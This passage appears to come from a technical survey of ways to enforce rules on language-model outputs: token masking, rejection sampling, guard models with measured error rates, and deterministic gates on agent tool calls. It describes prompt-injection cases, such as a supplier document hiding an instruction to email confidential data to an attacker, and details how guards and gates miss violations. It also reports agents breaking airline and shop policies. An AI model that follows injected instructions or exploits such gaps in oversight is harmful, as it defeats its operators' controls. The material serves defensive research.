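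The jump from 23.1% to 86.7% probably reflects the scoring more than the model's ability. Nguyen and colleagues counted correct answers as wrong if they were in fenced JSON or in JSON that followed free text, so forbidding those formats could not lower the score. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered the score of Qwen3.5-4B by 6.6% on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

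In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, each with a place for reasoning before the answer. They counted a correct answer even if its format was invalid. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it changed significantly with the prompt alone.

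In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) found that masking lowered scores more than format prompts did on 500 competition mathematics problems. Asking six models for a format lowered their scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% with the format prompt and 47.6% with both the format prompt and the mask. They attribute the further drop to the mask forcing tokens, such as an opening brace, that the model would rarely have written at that point.

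The results probably differ partly because the models had different amounts of room to reason. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 using a schema with only an answer field. The masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, an intermediate step. The correct answer is 14. Without a mask, a model can ignore the requested format, work through the problem in plain text and still get credit for the right answer. An answer-only mask blocks that plain-text work.

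That explanation doesn't fit Ray's calendar test, in which every unmasked output was already valid. If the mask permitted those outputs and nothing else changed, only chance could have lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. The mask may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or the order of fields. The prompts may also have differed. The prompt that Ray prints doesn't name the required fields, yet the unmasked model supplied them every time. A software fault is possible too, since SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the engine that ran it.

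Training can also leave a model unprepared for an unusual format. GPT-5.4 nano did well with masked JSON, but Lee and colleagues found that masked XML cut its accuracy on mathematics by 59 points. The model wrote placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of solutions. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on an XML prompt, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average from format instructions, and neither did GPT-5.4 nano without a mask. The losses measured on small open models may therefore be weak evidence about the strongest current models.

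### Reasoning freely, then constraining the answer

If a rule applies only to the final answer, the model can reason in free text first. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues do this in a single reply. The decoder applies no mask until the model writes a trigger token, and then enforces the schema for the answer. They compared two sets of triggers by accuracy on GSM8K, without worked examples in the prompt. One set contained only the end-of-text marker, and the other also contained an opening brace.

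| Model | JSON throughout | Switch at a brace or the end | Switch only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9% | 59.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% | 65.8% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7% | 61.9% | 93.4% |

A brace can appear in the middle of the working, for example in a formula. If the decoder switches to JSON at that brace, it makes the model answer before it has finished reasoning. Waiting for the marker that ends the reasoning avoids this, and the JSON adds only 5 to 20 tokens. The decoder also needs a limit on the length of the reasoning, in case the model never stops.

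The final step can still introduce errors. In one case, the reasoning ended with $52,500 but the answer field contained "52". Both were wrong, since the correct answer was 25,000. Reasoning freely first can also lower accuracy. On the four-name task, Qwen3-8B scored 74.0% this way and 78.4% with JSON throughout.

A system can also make two calls, one to solve the problem and one to put the solution into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Turning on a model's hidden reasoning improved 43 and worsened 11. Reddy and colleagues found that a free-text draft followed by masked output raised a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 47.6% to 58.6% on the competition problems, still well below the 70.8% that model scored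 without a mask.

These methods leave the reasoning unconstrained, so if a rule forbids certain content anywhere in the output, the system must either check the reasoning separately or remove it before anyone sees it.

### A test for a particular task

A designer can measure the effect of a mask on their own task:

1. Collect a few hundred typical inputs with known answers.
2. Write one prompt that describes the format, with the reasoning before the answer.
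3. Run every input twice, with the mask off and on, keeping the prompt, sampling settings and length limit the same.
4. Record whether each answer is correct in any form, and whether it is both correct and usable by the receiving program.

Suppose the results are:

| | Mask off | Mask on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in any form | 80% | 74% |
| Correct and usable | 65% | 74% |

The mask lowers the accuracy of the model's answers by 6 points, but it raises the share of correct answers that the program receives by 9 points. Reading the correct outputs that the mask forbids may show how to recover the lost accuracy, for example by permitting another notation or allowing more space for intermediate steps. A third run, with no mention of the format in the prompt, measures how much the format instructions themselves lower accuracy.

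If the share of correct and usable answers falls when the mask is on, the designer should suspect a fault in the set-up. They can compare the exact prompts sent to the model with and without the mask. They can also pass the usable outputs from the unmasked run through the masking engine, which should accept all of them.

To judge whether a difference is due to chance, the designer should count only the inputs whose result changed. If the mask corrects 30 answers and spoils 12, there are 42 changes and the difference is 18. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference larger than twice the square root of the number of changes, which is about 13 here, so the improvement is probably real.

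## Filtering finished outputs, retrying and guard models

Masking needs access to the decoder and a rule that a program can check on unfinished text. A designer can instead let the model generate normally, check each finished output and return only one that passes. This works even with closed models, but the system may have to generate many drafts before one passes, and it can't show users the text as the model writes it.

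### How many attempts retrying takes

Let *a* be the acceptance probability, the chance that one draft passes. The system always makes one attempt and starts again with probability 1 − *a*, so the expected number of attempts *E* satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *a*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*a*. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *a*)ᴺ.

In the two-token model from the first section, *a* is 0.45 and the system needs 2.2 attempts on average. If *a* is 0.01, it needs 100.

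| Attempts allowed | All fail, *a* = 0.45 | All fail, *a* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 99% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 90% |
| 100 | practically never | 37% |

Reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes 8 attempts in the first case and 459 in the second. For the SQLite test files that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated, *a* was about 0.004, so there is a 1.8% chance that all of 1,000 attempts would fail.

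An average acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose *a* is 0.90 for half the inputs and 0.01 for the other half. The average is 0.455, which suggests that ten attempts almost always suffice, but ten attempts would still fail on about 45% of inputs. Designers should therefore measure acceptance separately for each type of input.

These formulas assume independent drafts. A greedy decoder normally writes the same text every time, so retrying helps only if the decoder samples.

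### What the accepted outputs look like

Accepted samples follow the exact conditional distribution in general, as they do in the two-token model. If a model writes a permitted output *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the system returns it on attempt *k* with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ⁻¹ *p*(*y*), because the first *k* − 1 drafts must fail. Summing over all attempts gives *p*(*y*)/*a*, the exact conditional probability. A limit of *N* attempts doesn't change the proportions of permitted outputs, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. A limit on total time can change them, because it cuts off long outputs more often than short ones.

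*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this matters. Suppose a model gives a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times the probability of one saying Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the first is still 100 times as probable afterwards. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that only exact conditioning preserves all such ratios.

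Rejected drafts can be used to find permitted texts faster. An older method avoids redrawing invalid texts it has already seen. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) extends it by also ruling out other beginnings that can't lead to a permitted text. Removing only forbidden outputs leaves the relative probabilities of permitted ones unchanged, so the samples stay exact. In the two-token model, ruling out `xa` after one rejection would raise the probability of *a* from 0.45 to 0.90.

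A system can approximate the constrained argmax by collecting *N* accepted samples and returning the one with the highest score. If the best permitted output has conditional probability *q*, the samples include it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. In the two-token model *q* is 0.78, so three accepted samples include `ya` 99% of the time. For long texts *q* may be so small that the system never draws the best output, but 300 accepted samples still have a 95% chance of including an output from the top 1% of the conditional distribution. Collecting them takes 300/*a* drafts on average, or 30,000 if *a* is 0.01.

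Many systems instead retry with an error message in the prompt. The first draft follows the model's original distribution, but later drafts follow its distribution for a different prompt. If the message makes the two-token model write `xb` 60% of the time, `ya` 30% and a forbidden text 10%, the system returns `xb` with probability 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.60/0.90, or 47%. The exact conditional share is 22%, and the constrained argmax is never `xb`, so this method matches neither standard. It can still be better when the task needs only one valid answer, especially if the model is misapplying the rule and would otherwise repeat the same mistake.

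### Training a model to pass more often

Kim and colleagues show why a designer can't use ordinary fine-tuning to replace a filter that few drafts pass. A language model's last step turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero, so every text the model could write before fine-tuning remains possible afterwards.

They also prove a more general limit. If NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, there is a language model and a polynomial-time filter whose combined distribution can't be reproduced by any next-token model that computes each probability in polynomial time. In the proof, the model writes a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables, and the filter checks whether the values satisfy the formula. Only satisfiable formulas can pass the filter, so a next-token model with the same distribution would give every unsatisfiable formula a probability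 of zero. Computing a formula's probability would then solve SAT in polynomial time.

Like the earlier hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, and it doesn't prevent a trained model from coming close to the target. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD (which has nothing to do with guard models), trains a model to approximate the exact conditional distribution and then filters its drafts. Let *g* be the exact conditional distribution, *t* the trained model, *t*′ the distribution of its accepted drafts and *a*ₜ its acceptance probability. Then

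KL(*g*‖*t*) = KL(*g*‖*t*′) − log *a*ₜ

The left side measures how far the trained model is from the target. The right side splits this gap into the distortion that remains after filtering and a term that grows as fewer drafts pass. Neither term can be negative, so reducing the total lowers the upper limit on both. If the total is 1, for example, at least 37% of drafts pass and the distortion is at most 1. For the original model, the distortion is zero and the whole gap comes from rejected drafts.

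One test required a 30-token text to contain the word "amazing". Only 0.23% of the original model's drafts did. Training raised this to 41.6%, with a remaining divergence of 0.633. For comparison, Kim and colleagues built a sampler that lets the model write freely but forces "amazing" as the last token if the word has not yet appeared, much as a token mask with a length limit would. All its texts contained the word, but its divergence was 6.06.

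Asking for the word in the prompt also raised acceptance, but the accepted texts were more alike (average similarity 0.488, compared with 0.365 under the exact distribution) and tended to use the word near the beginning. Prompting was most useful for supplying accepted drafts at the start of training. That training sampled about 800,000 drafts for a single rule, so it makes sense only for a rule that a system will apply many times.

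In a second test, a story with a sad opening had to end happily. The filter was a sentiment classifier that accepted a story only if the last sentence scored above 0.98. Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Accepted stories are guaranteed to meet the classifier's threshold, but a reader may not find their endings happy.

### Deterministic tests and guard models

A deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same output. It might parse JSON, count words, run a program's tests or check that the items on an invoice add up to the total. It can also apply logical rules to recorded facts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog, a rule language from database research, because its evaluation always ends and gives one well-defined result. A Datalog rule can also call a classifier, but the verdict is then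 only as reliable as the classifier.

Many important rules have no such test. Judging tone, intent or harm depends on meaning and context, and nobody has a general formula for either. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no slur, so a filter based on banned words would let it through. In another example, someone describes how hard and freeing it was to come out to their parents. That statement mentions a sensitive subject but is harmless. Gemma-2-9B, a small general language model, classified both correctly.

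A guard model reads the output, usually together with the conversation and a policy in ordinary language, and returns a verdict. Toolkits such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let developers run guard models and deterministic tests around a chatbot. Many earlier guards learned a fixed list of harms, such as violence and hate speech, but businesses also have rules of their own. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, built a guard for such rules in four steps:

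1. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as not giving discounts or discussing religion. With the help of language models, they expanded these to 5,000 rules and combined them into 40,000 policies.
2. Language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot follows or breaks each policy.
3. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, which is easier than judging a whole policy. People who checked 743 labels agreed with 92.6% of them.
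4. They fine-tuned small language models on these conversations and an equal number of examples from older safety datasets, and then applied reinforcement learning.

The guard can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, and it can explain a violation. On a separate test set with new policies, the largest version scored an F1 of 73.1 with reasoning and 72.5 without. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard scored 23.7, though both did much better on standard safety tests.

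A guard model may fail to apply a new policy in its prompt if it has learned to link certain content with certain labels. *SingGuard* (2026) counters this by training on the same content under different policies and recomputing the correct label for each policy.

A guard's explanation can also serve as the error message for a retry. Hoover and colleagues tried this with Ministral-8B on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Retrying with DynaGuard's explanations raised accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guards left it unchanged or lowered it slightly.

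### How often guard models are wrong

Hu compared models on identical items from seven safety datasets, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. These are the results for general language models that received an instruction to act as moderators:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
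| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Four dedicated guard models, tested on six of the datasets, each raised fewer false alarms than the open general models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

In most applications far fewer than half of outputs are harmful, so a guard's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful and a guard has GPT-5.4 mini's error rates. It catches 81 of the 100 harmful outputs and flags 960 harmless ones, so 92% of its flags are false alarms. The true share of false alarms may be lower, because some of Hu's harmless items were chosen to look harmful.

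Retrying makes missed violations more common. If a fifth of drafts break the rule, checking a single draft with this guard lets a violation through 3.9% of the time. If the system retries until a draft passes, 5.1% of the returned outputs break the rule. If 99% of drafts break it, about 96% of the returned outputs do too, because the guard is far more likely to miss a violation than the model is to write a permitted draft. The proof about accepted samples still holds, but it applies to the outputs that the guard passes, which may differ greatly from those that obey the rule.

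Sending doubtful cases to people helps if the guard tends to be less confident when it is wrong. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B.

Long policies are harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule that a conversation broke, typically five to seven. The first of its three levels has about 16 independent rules per policy. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules, and the third expresses the rules in invented terms that the policy defines. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the list was exactly right.

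| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Most filters don't need an exact list of violations, since one correctly identified violation is enough to reject an output. Some mismatches may also be errors in the labels, which came from a vote among language models, though experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels just over 90% of the time. Tests can still target the mistakes the models made, such as blaming the chatbot for claims it had only quoted or denied, or applying an exception after noticing one matching phrase. Giving the models one rule at a time, together with its related exceptions and conditions,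 greatly helped the smaller guard but requires a separate call for every rule. When given the whole policy, GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of cases, so a system needs a default for when the guard gives no verdict.

A guard can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language models the same policy and the same record of an agent's actions several times, with the temperature at zero to minimise randomness. Two runs disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge of answer quality and got the same verdict in all ten runs for only 40 of 50 comparisons. By contrast, Hu found almost no variation between runs for open models with greedy decoding, so a designer who needs repeatable verdicts may do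 better running a guard on their own hardware.

Rewording a policy can also change verdicts. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their meaning, reversed 9.1% more verdicts than repetition alone for DeepSeek-V3.2, but had no such effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models responded to changes in the policy's meaning. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Different models agreed on only 63% to 88% of cases.

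The time a guard takes depends mainly on whether it writes out its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 3 and 792 for GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons in text. RealGuard reasons in the model's internal states and takes 57 milliseconds, with an F1 on user requests of 82.8, compared with 81.0 for GuardReasoner. Adding explicit logic can change the balance of errors. *PL-Guard* (2026), which combines a model's judgements with probabilistic rules, let through 0.5% of unsafe replies and blocked 14.4% of legitimate requests, while a language model acting as judge let through 6.0% and blocked 5.2%. Both took roughly 30 seconds per example, including the time to write the reply.

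### Choosing between the four methods

If a formula can express the rule, a formal check is usually better than a guard model. On customer-service tasks, Kamath and colleagues found that agents running on open models followed the rules 73.8% of the time with DynaGuard and 100% with a formal check. Qwen3-32B completed 9.6% of the retail tasks without breaking the rules when it used DynaGuard, and 53.3% with the formal check. The comparison favors the formal check because none of these rules depended on tone or intent.

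| | Constrained argmax | Token masking | Deterministic filter | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | best permitted output, if the solver finishes | finished text obeys the rule | any output that passes obeys the rule | none, since the guard can miss violations |
| Access to the model | scores for possible outputs | next-token probabilities, or a provider's masking feature | finished output | finished output |
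| Cost | often small, but exponential in the worst case | a little work per token | 1/*a* drafts on average | the same, plus a guard run for each draft |
| When nothing passes | an exact solver can prove that no permitted output exists | the text may reach its length limit unfinished | no output, and no proof that none exists | the same, and the guard may have rejected good drafts |
| Rules covered | rules over a fixed set of decisions, or ones an automaton can check | syntax, and other rules a program can check on unfinished text | anything a program can test | anything a person can describe, including tone, intent and harm |

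A system can combine masks, filters and guard models. For an email to a customer about a refund, a mask can enforce the JSON format, a filter can compare the amount with the order, and a guard model can check whether the tone is polite. The system should run the filter first so that the guard model doesn't process drafts with the wrong amount.

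## Enforcing rules on an agent's tool calls

An agent may cancel a flight or move money halfway through a conversation, so a check on its final reply comes too late to prevent such actions. The tool call is the last point at which a program can stop them. Rules are also easier to apply to a tool call than to prose, because a call consists of a tool's name and labelled arguments, whereas prose can express the same intention in many ways.

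A gate is deterministic code that checks each proposed tool call and allows or blocks it. Many tools need one because they carry out any well-formed call. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) describe an airline's cancellation tool that checks only whether the reservation exists. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates conversations between customers and an agent. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error to alert the agent or its operator.

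### One cancellation, step by step

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. Under the airline's rules, the agent must first check that the customer has not flown any part of the trip.

1. The agent looks up the reservation. No rule restricts lookups, so the gate allows the call and adds its name, arguments and result to the trace.
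2. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool, with the arguments "RES123" and "other" (the reason). The gate holds the call, so nothing has changed yet.
3. The gate adds the proposed call provisionally to the trace and evaluates every rule that restricts cancellations. The rule on flown trips requires an earlier check on the same reservation, with the result that no flight has been flown.
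4. The trace contains a lookup but no such check, so the gate blocks the call.
5. Instead of a result from the tool, the agent receives a message that names the broken rule and the missing check.
6. The agent runs the check, which finds no flown flights, and the gate records this.
7. The agent proposes the cancellation again. The rule now holds, and the tool runs.

A check on a different reservation would not satisfy the rule, which compares reservation numbers. The airline's other rules apply to the same call. For example, a customer may cancel only if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or they have insurance. If the customer also wants a refund, the amount must come from the reservation lookup. To enforce this, the gate has to record which earlier results contributed to each value, since a made-up amount can look like a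 genuine one.

### Turning a policy document into rules

Companies write their policies for people, so the policies have to be translated into rules that software can enforce. *NOMOS* describes a compiler that does most of this automatically. A program splits the policy into clauses. For each clause, a language model picks a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed", and the tools the condition should block. The compiler repeats this five times, keeps the rules that most attempts produced, and checks them against the list of available tools.

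The checks catch rules that could never work as intended. A shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 had faults of this kind, as did 7 of the 53 for the shop. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules that the compiler produced could not work.

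A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required staff to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The developers found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests the agent made in conversations that ended successfully.

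### Deciding which facts count

The gate also needs trustworthy facts, so *NOMOS* takes them only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a malicious document leads the agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, the gate does not treat that claim as a fact.

A customer's confirmation covers only one attempt at a call. In one conversation, a customer agreed to a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second call. The rule protects customers from an agent that gradually changes what they agreed to, but here the agent was retrying the same booking. It could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it transferred the customer to a person instead.

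Some rules depend on where information came from. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a gate that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with links from each event to the later ones it may have influenced. In their example, an agent reads a document from a supplier, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent then reads a confidential file and proposes an email to an outside address. The email tool itself is harmless, and an email that drew only on public documents would be fine. FORGE applies three rules:

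- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is confidential input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- The gate blocks any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules are recursive, so they apply to a chain of any length. If one agent reads the document and passes a summary to another, the second agent's email is tainted too. A gate that checked only the second agent's calls would miss the connection.

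FORGE treats the model as a black box and doesn't determine which of the texts the model read shaped the email. In the example, the agent had seen both documents before it proposed the email, so FORGE counts the email as depending on both, whatever it contains. This makes the rule hard to evade, but it also blocks a harmless email the agent writes after reading the same two documents.

### Checking while the model writes, or before it starts

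Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built to enforce rules about the order of tool calls, starts checking a call while the model is still generating it. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call is complete, a solver determines whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another, with a penalty that makes the model less likely to repeat it.

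This requires access to the model's token probabilities. With a closed model, Agent-C has to discard the whole reply and send the prompt again, which takes more computation. Either way, a forbidden call never reaches the tool. If the attempts run out, the system adds an error message to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

Blocking a bad call may not help if an earlier, permitted call has already made the task impossible. Soteria, a system from He and colleagues, therefore has the model write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps with branches that depend on the results, such as "if the customer booked within 24 hours, cancel; otherwise decline". Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, then tries to prove three things about every path through the plan: each call meets the tool's stated requirements, the plan never gets stuck,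 and the complete path obeys every rule. A plan that looked up the reservation and cancelled it without checking the 24-hour condition would fail, and the model would receive the error and revise the plan.

Dafny can verify short plans more easily, so Soteria keeps a library of verified procedures, such as cancelling and refunding, that a plan can use as single steps. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. Planning also helps with rules about what must happen later. One rule for file-handling tasks requires the agent to read back every file it writes. When the agent writes a file, a gate can't tell whether the agent will read it back, but Dafny can check that every successful path in the plan includes that read.

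The model may depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also uses a gate. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini, verified plans alone left 12 violations across 50 airline tasks, and adding the gate reduced this to zero. For high-risk work, a strict mode permits only the calls that the plan lists for the current step. This would block even a harmless lookup of a second reservation while the agent is cancelling the first.

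### Advice after a block

An agent told only that a call is forbidden may propose it again. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines the gate with advice about what to do next. Its example is a company's travel policy, which requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is left.

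MENTOR expresses the rules about order in temporal logic and turns them into a game on a graph, in which the agent chooses calls and its environment determines their results. MENTOR analyses the graph in advance to find which calls would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the task closer to completion. A solver handles the rules about the calls' arguments.

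Suppose the agent starts by booking a train from Toronto to Chicago. MENTOR blocks the call, returns the rule about checking the distance, and suggests a distance check with the two cities filled in. If the agent later tries to book a business-class flight for a trip that isn't urgent, the solver finds permitted arguments, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. The agent can't declare the task finished while the booking is outstanding, unless it has reached a limit on the number of calls.

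The verdicts are not fully deterministic, because MENTOR uses a language model to turn the user's request and any free-text results into facts, such as whether the trip is urgent. If the model gets a fact wrong, the gate can enforce a correct rule based on false information.

### Violations, task success and speed

AgentSpec and Progent, both from 2025, preceded these systems and often serve as baselines. In AgentSpec, each rule specifies a trigger, the conditions to check and the response to a violation. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. A language model can write these restrictions for each user request.

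The table shows results without and with a gate. The shop tasks are the retail part of τ²-bench.

| Source | Model and tasks | Rule-following | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, airline | – | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| *NOMOS* | Gemma 4 26B, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes broke a rule | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| *NOMOS* | Gemma 4 26B, shop | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes broke a rule | 52.4% → 50.2% |
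| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | 77.4% → 100% compliance | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Anand and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, airline | – | 34% → 61% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 11 → 0 violations | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 17 → 0 violations | 46.5% → 90.4% |

The rows measure success differently. Anand et al. count a task as solved only if the agent gets it right in all five runs. Kamath et al. and He et al. count it only if the agent also breaks no rules.

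Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish more tasks. On the airline tasks, a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong state, so the agent fails, whereas a block gives it another chance. Reddy and colleagues used four simple checks, and their result held up when they ran each task 15 more times, with success rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks could be chance. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them, because the check uses the database rather than the customer's story.

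The check on whether a reservation may be cancelled produced nearly all the benefit. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A check on baggage charges blocked 42 calls, 40 of them mistakenly. Gates did not help with the shop tasks that Reddy and colleagues tried, because the shop's tools already reject most forbidden calls.

Soteria had no violations in any of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. He et al. scored violations with the same rules that Soteria enforces, so a correctly working gate was bound to reach zero, whether or not the rules matched the written policy. Task success is more informative. Soteria beat the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on the shop tasks. Without a plan, this model often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. It made the required type of change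 in 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100% under Soteria.

Some of Soteria's gains are less certain. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4 mini and fewer planning retries, the agent completed 50.8% without a violation under Soteria and 48.0% under AgentSpec, a difference that could be chance. On file-handling tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without a gate and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria did better on tasks completed without a violation only because Opus broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed without a gate.

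*NOMOS* counts violations against a separate, handwritten set of rules, which makes the figures a better test of the translation. But the airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 compared with 353. This can mean that an agent breaks fewer rules only because it does less, although this one completed more tasks. On the shop tasks, the number of changes hardly fell, so inactivity can't explain the drop in violations there.

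The newer systems mostly do better than the earlier ones in their own developers' tests. Anand and colleagues report that an agent using the open model Gemma 4 on shop tasks succeeded in all five runs on 16% of tasks without a gate, 19% with AgentSpec, 21% with Progent and 40% with MENTOR. Agents using AgentSpec or Progent often repeated the same blocked call because they got no advice about what to do instead.

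Gates can also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The table gives results from *NOMOS* for simulated banking tasks and covers only the version of Progent in which a language model writes the restrictions.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
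| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Progent derives its restrictions from the user's request. A request to pay the bill in a certain file doesn't name the recipient, so the restrictions can't exclude an attacker's account. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. This stops the attack, but it also blocks the genuine bill if its account number appears only in the file. The rule also allows unwanted payments to past recipients, which the agent made in 8 of 288 attacks. These didn't count as successful attacks because the money didn't go to the attacker.

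The checks themselves take very little time. *NOMOS* reports an average of 3 microseconds per decision, while having a language model judge each change made a run 74% longer. Such a guard model can also miss violations. Soteria's gate is fast too, but writing and verifying a plan typically adds 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each conversation turn, depending on the model. It also raised the price of an airline task with GPT-5.4 mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

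### How a gate can fail

Mistakes in translating the policy into rules are the most common problem. One clause of the airline's policy says that customers cannot modify basic economy flights, but another lets them upgrade to a better cabin. The compiled rule in *NOMOS* blocks every change to a basic economy booking, so it refused several upgrades that the policy allows. For the same policy, He and colleagues wrote a rule that permits a change if the cabin changes too. Read literally, it would also accept an upgrade that switches the customer to different flights, which the policy forbids.

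A rule may also be missing. On the shop tasks, 40 violations got past the NOMOS gate, and 21 of them broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. He et al. spent a few hours on the rules for each benchmark, checking a language model's translation by hand, but still found wrong and missing rules when they examined the results.

Even a correct rule can fail if it relies on a wrong description of a tool. In NOMOS, one rule was meant to stop emails to people the user hadn't named. It read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule never found a value to check and let every email through. Soteria's proofs also rely on a description of what each tool returns. If a real result contradicts the description, Soteria stops the run because its proof may no longer be valid, but the tool that returned the result has already acted.

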